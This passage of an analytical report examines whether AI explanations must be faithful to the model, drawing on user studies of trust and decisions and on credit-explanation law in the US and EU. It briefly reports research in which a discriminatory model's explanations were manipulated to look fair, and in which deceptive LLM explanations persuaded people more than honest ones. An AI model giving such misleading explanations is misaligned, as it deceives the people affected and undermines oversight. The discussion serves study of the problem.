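In Watson's example, Dr Jill wants an explanation in terms of genes and cells, so that she can spot the warning signs in future patients. Jack wants one in terms of familiar bodily functions, and hopes to treat himself by changing his habits. Watson follows van Fraassen in treating explanation as a relation between a theory, a fact and a context, and concludes that it should be a dialogue in which people can ask follow-up questions. LIME and SHAP do not allow this. In 2022 Watson could name only a few interactive tools, such as MUSE, which lets users choose which features the explanation covers. Language models have since made such dialogues much easier to offer. But Jack's and Dr Jill's aims both concern his disease, and even a perfect dialogue about f could give them only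 leads to investigate.

Anyone who hears an explanation forms a mental model of the AI. In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) suggest that the explanation has succeeded, and the dialogue can stop, once this mental model is *coherent*, meaning that a sufficient search finds no behaviour that contradicts it. They leave it to society or regulators to decide how long to search. A contradiction along the way is not a failure, since the person can revise the mental model and continue. They consider faithfulness useful for reaching coherence but not necessary.

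They also describe how a true explanation can still mislead. Suppose debris on a self-driving car's camera makes it misread a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h, and at that speed a bump it hasn't detected throws it off the road and into a wall. People who hear only about the sign may assume that speed alone caused the crash, and would then expect crashes on smooth roads too. People tend to fill such gaps by imagining what a human would have done.

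### Helpful but false

An explanation can satisfy or persuade people and still misdescribe the model. Watson cites work by Pruthi and colleagues, who manipulated a discriminatory language model so that its explanations made it look fair to people in a user study. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which deceptive explanations from language models changed people's beliefs more often than honest ones did.

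Some current proposals make this risk greater. Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, want AI systems to answer "Why does this make sense?" rather than "How did the algorithm decide?". For example, a nurse would get a medical reason for changing a patient's dose instead of a list of SHAP values. But a language model can produce a plausible medical reason for the wrong dose. Meske and colleagues present their approach as complementing existing methods, and acknowledge that somebody has to work out how to keep such explanations faithful.

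Pragmatists reply that lasting success requires some truth, because a badly false explanation would sooner or later lead its users to a wrong prediction. Páez drops factivity, the requirement that an explanation be true, but he still expects people who understand a model to draw correct conclusions about what it would do. A surrogate must therefore be "true enough" of the model, and "causal enough" for its users to see how the parts depend on one another.

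This reply works for people who use a model often and in varied ways. If Dr Jill believed that f uses potassium, she might discover her mistake when she corrected a mistyped potassium level and the diagnosis stayed the same. But she could read thousands of ordinary records, in which low potassium accompanies a fast heart rate, without seeing anything that contradicted her belief. Jack gets only one explanation of one diagnosis and may never see f run again, so he could be satisfied with a false explanation and never find out.

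### Do faithful explanations earn more trust?

User studies measure several kinds of help. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) sorts them into how well people perform a task, whether they know when to trust the model, and how much they say they understand and trust it.

In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) varied both the model and the explanation to study trust. They analysed the answers of 286 people, who each judged whether 15 tweets were offensive, before and after seeing a classifier's verdicts. The classifier was right 97, 76 or 3 per cent of the time. Some people saw no explanation, and others saw four highlighted words in each tweet, either the words that mattered most to the classifier or words chosen at random. To check what they call fidelity,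 the researchers ran the classifiers on the highlighted words alone. The classifiers gave their original verdict at least 97 per cent of the time with the important words, and at most 77 per cent with the random words. The table shows people's average trust scores from a questionnaire.

| Classifier's accuracy | No explanation | Important words | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
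| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

The classifier's accuracy affected trust more than the explanations did, and no explanation increased trust. Faithfulness made a clear difference only for the classifier with medium accuracy, where explanations made of random words lowered trust.

People's behaviour did not match what they reported. When the most accurate classifier made a mistake, people abandoned a correct judgement to follow it in 36 per cent of the possible cases if they saw the important words, 17 per cent if they saw random words, and 6 per cent if they saw no explanation. The faithful explanations therefore seem to have made a good classifier more persuasive even when it was wrong. This evidence is thin, because each condition had only about 32 people and each of them had about one chance to follow a mistake by this classifier. Papenmeier and colleagues also call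 their measure ambiguous. Random words usually look senseless, so the study did not test the case that worries critics most, which is an unfaithful explanation that looks right.

Explanations can also raise trust. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), people gave an AI code reviewer an average trust score of 3.99 with full explanations and 3.41 with little or no explanation. The extra trust helped them only if the reviewer was reliable enough to justify it. To find out, researchers have to compare people's decisions with the right answers. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) does this by recording drone operators' decisions before and after they see an explanation, which can show when they abandon a correct judgement for wrong advice.

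### Do explanations help people predict the model?

Prediction is closer to what Páez means by understanding. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) showed people 89 photographs and asked which of two labels an image network had given each one. The network had mislabelled 59 of them. One group of 41 people saw only the photographs, and another of 46 also saw saliency maps.

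Without maps, people guessed that the network was right 73 per cent of the time. Yang and colleagues think people start by assuming that an AI sees what they see, and then compare its saliency map with the one they would have drawn themselves. In symbols, the probability they give to label c, after seeing photograph x and map e, is

$$P(c\mid e,x)\;\propto\;p(e\mid c,x)\,P(c\mid x)$$

The last term is their guess without the map. The term before it increases as the map more closely resembles what they would have highlighted to justify label c. To estimate that term, the researchers had other people mark the regions that mattered for each label. The theory's predictions for the 89 photographs had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's actual success.

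The maps raised people's success by about 14 percentage points when the network was wrong and lowered it by about 3 points when the network was right, though the drop could be due to chance. They lowered success on 33 of the 89 photographs. According to the theory, even a perfectly faithful map can lower success. If the network correctly recognises a toaster from an odd patch of the photograph, people who see that patch highlighted will suspect a mistake.

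The average gain of 8 points also depends on how often the network was wrong. If both effects stayed the same for a network that was right 90 per cent of the time, the maps would lower people's overall success by about 1 point (0.1 × 14 − 0.9 × 3 = −1.3). They would still be useful to someone looking for mistakes.

Other kinds of explanation have not done much better. Páez cites an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues in which counterfactuals alone did not help people identify the factor behind a system's advice or predict its advice in new situations. Rules helped people identify the factor but not predict the advice. Páez takes the failure of counterfactuals as evidence that people need general rules instead of isolated cases, but by his own standard the rules provided little understanding either.

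### Do explanations improve decisions?

Most people who consult a model want to make a good decision, not to predict the model's output. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) therefore measure an explanation's value by how much it improves a stated decision. In their example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. The payoff is 1 if the biopsy finds a disease, 0 if it finds nothing, and 0.5 if the doctor does not order one.

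They prove that an explanation is worth nothing to an ideal decision-maker. Let R be the best average payoff that such a person could achieve with the information listed. Then

$$R_{\text{record, output, explanation}}=R_{\text{record, output}}$$

The program computes the explanation from the record and the output, so the explanation can't contain anything new about the disease. Real doctors, unlike an ideal doctor, don't know how likely the disease is for every possible record, so an explanation can help them only by drawing their attention to something in the record that they would have missed or misjudged. Guo and colleagues calculate that, on real hospital data, the whole record improved the ideal payoff by about 0.12, a quarter of what the doctor could expect without it. No explanation based on that record could add more.

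In experiments, explanations usually add very little to AI advice. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) combined the results of 27 articles that measured correct decisions in classification tasks. People did better with AI advice and an explanation than with no help, but explanations brought only small gains over AI advice alone in comparisons covering 7,706 people. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be smaller still. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

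Marusich and colleagues found much the same with a language model's explanations. They asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or someone had a high income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right roughly 70 per cent of the time. Three-quarters of them also saw its explanation, in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. None of the styles changed people's accuracy significantly. Neutral explanations made people follow the predictions more often, and an exploratory analysis suggests the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones. The experiment could have missed a small benefit. If explanations made people follow both right and wrong predictions 5 percentage points more often, accuracy would rise by only 2 points (0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5).

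Explanations that show similar cases may be an exception. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two experiments in which these were the only explanations that improved people's overall performance, while highlighting important features did not. In Guo and colleagues' hospital data, similar cases also contained more information about the disease than LIME or SHAP values. Haag's result is a reason not to conclude too much from two experiments. Even if the effect is real, it may have little to do with faithfulness, because seeing a similar patient could help Dr Jill diagnose Jack even if f never compared him with anyone.

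### Which kinds of help require faithfulness?

An explanation that is false of f could help Jack and Dr Jill in some of these ways but not in others.

| Kind of help | Can an unfaithful explanation provide it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trust or satisfaction | Yes | Dr Jill finds the story about Jack's trip abroad convincing |
| Predicting f on ordinary records | Yes | The belief that f uses potassium gives the right answers |
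| Predicting f on altered records, or repairing it | Not reliably | The same belief fails when only the potassium level changes |
| Rejecting an output because f had a bad reason | Not reliably | Dr Jill has to know that f relied on the hospital ward |
| Making the right decision about Jack | Yes | "It's because of a hormone imbalance" leads to the right test |

An explanation must be faithful when people use it to change the model's inputs, repair the model or challenge its reasons. Even then, they usually need to know only what the output depended on, not the steps in between. A faithful explanation may still not help them if they misinterpret it, as the saliency maps show.

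A hospital that chose explanations only by how often they led doctors to the right decision could therefore choose ones that misdescribe f. Jack might get excellent treatment as a result. But if f had relied on the ward where a nurse took his blood, nobody would find out, and f could misdiagnose the next patient from that ward.

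## Which standard does the law require?

When American lenders refuse someone credit, they must give their main reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them, and those reasons must correctly describe how they made the decision. Lenders therefore can't accept explanations that misdescribe f, whereas the hospital could if it decided that good treatment was enough.

### Reasons for refusing credit

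The US Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and extended it in 1976 to race, religion, age and other characteristics. The 1976 amendments also introduced the *adverse action notice*, in which a lender gives the "principal reasons" for refusing credit or making its terms worse. Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers, contains the detailed requirements. The CFPB's *Circular 2022-03* (2022) points out that a lender cannot just tell applicants that their score was too low. The software company's reply to Jack, that f is very accurate, would not be enough either.

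CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation, requires that the reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". A lender that uses a scoring system may name only factors that the system scored, and may not leave out any principal reason. This standard requires faithfulness, so it rules out observational Shapley values whenever they give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. It does not require plausibility or accuracy about the world. If the age of an applicant's car counted against her, the lender must say so in the notice, even if nobody can see how the car's age relates to repaying a loan.

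An explanation of a different model is not enough. When a lender relies on a credit score, a separate law requires it to disclose up to four or five key factors behind that score, but the lender must still give the reasons for its own refusal.

Even the order of steps can affect which reasons a lender must give. Suppose one lender runs a scoring system first and has a loan officer review only the applications that pass, while another has the officer go first. Both refuse the same people, but if an applicant would fail both stages, the first lender must give reasons from the scoring system and the second must give reasons from the officer's review. The heart-first and potassium-first procedures differed in the same way. The interpretation does not require this much detail about the steps inside the scoring system.

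The notice itself needs little detail. It doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough as a reason. The CFPB doesn't require a specific number of reasons, but thinks that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

Lenders also have some freedom in choosing which reasons to give. The CFPB describes two acceptable methods, and allows others that give substantially similar results to either. In one, the lender finds the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed. In the other, it uses the average for all applicants. Suppose an applicant scores 10 points for credit history and 20 for existing debt. If people who only just passed average 25 and 30, credit history is the main reason, because she is 15 points short on it and 10 short on debt. If all applicants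 average 30 and 45, debt is the main reason, because she is 25 points short on it and 20 short on credit history. Both reasons are true of the scoring system.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In a 2022 circular, the CFPB stated that lenders still had to give accurate reasons when they used complex algorithms. It withdrew the circular in May 2025, along with a 2023 circular on its sample notices and dozens of other guidance documents. Its notice in the Federal Register (2025) describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". The duty remains because it comes from the Act and Regulation B. But the CFPB announced that it would enforce only what the law strictly requires it to, which may make a misleading notice less risky for a lender.

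CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule that took effect on 21 July 2026, made a second change by removing the *effects test* from Regulation B. Under that test, a lender could be liable for using a neutral criterion that disproportionately harmed a protected group. Lenders still may not treat applicants differently because of their race or sex, or deliberately use a neutral criterion as a proxy for either. The rule did not change the notice requirements.

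Faithful reasons probably matter more as a result. Under the effects test, someone could begin an argument with the pattern of a lender's decisions. An applicant who alleges discrimination under the Act now needs evidence of what the lender relied on and, if it used a proxy, why. A faithful notice might show that a model used her postcode, but it could not show whether the lender had included postcodes to disadvantage people of her race, because that depends on the lender's intentions.

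### How a bank might choose the reasons

Both of the CFPB's example methods assume that each factor has a score of its own. This is true of a traditional scorecard, which adds up points, but in a machine-learning model the effect of one factor may depend on another. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, propose a procedure for such models. They worked at the bank Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on it. The procedure has four steps:

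1. Choose a reference record that the model would approve.
2. Calculate how much higher the refused applicant's log-odds of default are than the reference's.
3. Divide this difference among the factors, using Shapley values.
4. Name the factors with the largest shares.

The Shapley values here are *baseline* values, which fill in missing features from the single reference record instead of averaging over many people. They give nothing to a factor that the model doesn't use, so they meet the requirement to name only factors that the system scored. With two factors, the share of the first is

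$$E_1=\tfrac12\Bigl\{\bigl[f(x_1^D,x_2^D)-f(x_1^A,x_2^D)\bigr]+\bigl[f(x_1^D,x_2^A)-f(x_1^A,x_2^A)\bigr]\Bigr\}$$

where f is the model's log-odds of default, D marks the declined applicant's values and A marks the approved reference's. Nair and colleagues consider LIME unsuitable when the two records are far apart, because a straight line fitted near one may not fit the other.

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega analyse this procedure with their faithfulness functional. They prove that, among notices of a fixed length, the procedure always picks the one that scores highest on a version of faithfulness correlation. The bank therefore implicitly uses a measure of faithfulness, and they ask whether that measure suits the notices.

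Their example suggests that it may not. Suppose a short credit history and high utilization (using most of one's available credit) together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Delinquency (a record of late payments) adds 3 by itself, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The refused applicant has all four problems, and the reference has none. Credit history's share is ½[(4 − 0) + (0 − 0)] = 2, and utilization also gets 2. A notice with two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries, and omit the combination that added 4.

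But correcting either the applicant's credit history or her utilization would remove the whole 4, dividing her odds of default by about 55, whereas correcting the delinquency would divide them by about 20. If her log-odds were 3.5 above the lender's limit, correcting her utilization alone would get her the loan, but correcting just one of the two factors named in the notice would not. And if the utilization figure were wrong, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

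Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this problem, but Shanklin and colleagues point out that such a ranking assigns no effect to two factors when either is enough to trigger a penalty. The table compares the original example with a model in which either a short history or high utilization adds the full 4, and having both adds nothing more.

| Factor | Shapley share in both models | Fall if corrected alone: penalty needs both | Fall if corrected alone: either is enough |
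|---|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| High utilization | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The Shapley shares are identical in the two models, although the applicant has to correct only one of the first two factors in one model and both in the other. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses the Shapley ranking has to explain why having the largest share of the difference makes a factor a principal reason. The CFPB does not define "principal reason" that way. The paper does not propose a replacement rule.

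With only four factors, the lender could name all of them. But the applicant wouldn't know from this list whether she had to correct one factor or two. A sentence such as "correcting either your credit history or your utilization would have lowered your risk score" would make this clear, and it would be faithful to the model. But the CFPB's interpretation doesn't require that much detail.

### Which comparison suits the purpose?

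Baseline Shapley shares always add up to the difference between the applicant and the reference. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that this does not show the lender chose an appropriate reference. It also warns that a share for a group of related entries may not identify what to put in the notice. If the group covers credit cards, for example, the problem could be a high balance or a low limit.

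Nair and colleagues allow any reference that the model would approve. Their illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each feature. They also discuss the approved record closest to the applicant's, and a version of her record that changes only the features she can most easily improve. Shanklin and colleagues prefer a reference close to the limit for approval. Congress wanted the notices to help people correct mistakes and improve their applications. A comparison with an outstanding applicant could draw attention to differences that were not needed for approval. One of the CFPB's example methods also uses people who only just passed.

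Congress also wanted to discourage discrimination, on the theory that lenders who must explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate. This purpose favours a different comparison. Suppose a model adds 1 to the log-odds of everyone in a certain postcode, where most residents belong to one ethnic group. The formula gives the postcode a share of 0 if the reference lives in the same postcode as the applicant, but may give it a share of 1 if the reference lives elsewhere. The closest approved record will often have the same postcode, since moving house is a large change. A lender could therefore choose a reference that is very helpful to applicants but never reveals the use of postcodes.

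A test for discrimination should compare the applicant with a record that differs in the suspect feature, preferably with everything else the same. If the aim is to help the applicant get a loan, the lender should hold fixed the features she can't change and vary the others. Both comparisons can produce true statements about the model, so requiring accuracy doesn't determine which one to use. A notice could include both, but a regulator would probably find discrimination more easily by querying the model than by reading notices to individuals.

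### The right to an explanation in Europe

European law is more explicit about intelligibility. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to certain fully automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025.

A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman the judgment calls CK, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received suggested that her credit was very good. If so, the explanation lacked fidelity, because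 it implied the opposite of the actual output.

An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores produced by the same rule over a year, so that CK could check the explanation.

The CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be true of the model. It must also be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The model's complexity does not excuse a failure to explain it. An explanation can meet both requirements despite the factivity dilemma, because a short statement about part of a model can be strictly true.

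For example, the CJEU suggested that the Austrian court could find it enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Such a statement is close to a counterfactual explanation, and it must agree with the model on altered inputs. It cannot show the order of the model's steps, so "procedure" here presumably does not mean the exact computation.

The judgment does not say which changes to mention, but the purpose of the right gives some guidance. CK needs the explanation so that she can express her view and contest the decision. If her sex or date of birth had made a difference, she would need to know, even though she couldn't change either.

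A different part of the same GDPR article deals with truth about the person, by letting people check that the data about them are correct. CK could find out, for example, that a company had recorded her address wrongly. But even if the data were correct and the explanation faithful, the model could still be wrong about whether she would pay her phone bill.

The CJEU also rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. A company that claims such a secret must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. CK might therefore have to rely on an official to check whether her explanation is faithful.

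### The AI Act and its dates

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation. It applies when someone uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. Unlike the GDPR provision, this right does not require the decision to be fully automated. For this right to be useful, the explanation must be intelligible and must correctly describe how the organisation used the system. Article 86 doesn't require the explanation to be correct about what the system predicts, such as the person's creditworthiness.

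Leaseurope, which represents the leasing industry, notes that systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. Diagnostic software usually counts as high-risk too, but because it is a medical device, and Article 86 covers only the uses in a separate list. That list includes credit assessment but not ordinary diagnosis, so Jack probably could not use the right in Article 86.

It is less clear when the right begins to apply. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 113*, as amended in July 2026, the Act applies generally from 2 August 2026, but the main rules for high-risk systems on that list apply only from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those rules, so the earlier date appears to apply to it. But the postponed rules include the ones that classify systems as high-risk, so a lender could argue that no system counts as high-risk, and nobody can use the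 right, before December 2027.

### An official definition of accuracy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addressed the accuracy of explanations more directly in 2021, in four voluntary principles for explainable AI. A system should give reasons or evidence for its outputs, and its intended users should be able to understand them. Under the principle of *explanation accuracy*, an explanation should correctly reflect the reason for an output or the system's process. A system should also operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is sufficiently confident in its output.

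NIST separates the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the system's decisions, as this report separates faithfulness from reliability. But NIST accepts either the reason for an output or the process behind it, which leaves open whether an explanation has to describe the computation. It also treats intelligibility as a separate principle, so an explanation could be accurate but useless to the person who receives it.

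None of these rules prescribes a single method, and Shanklin and colleagues note that a provider free to choose the method can choose an explanation that is hard to contest.
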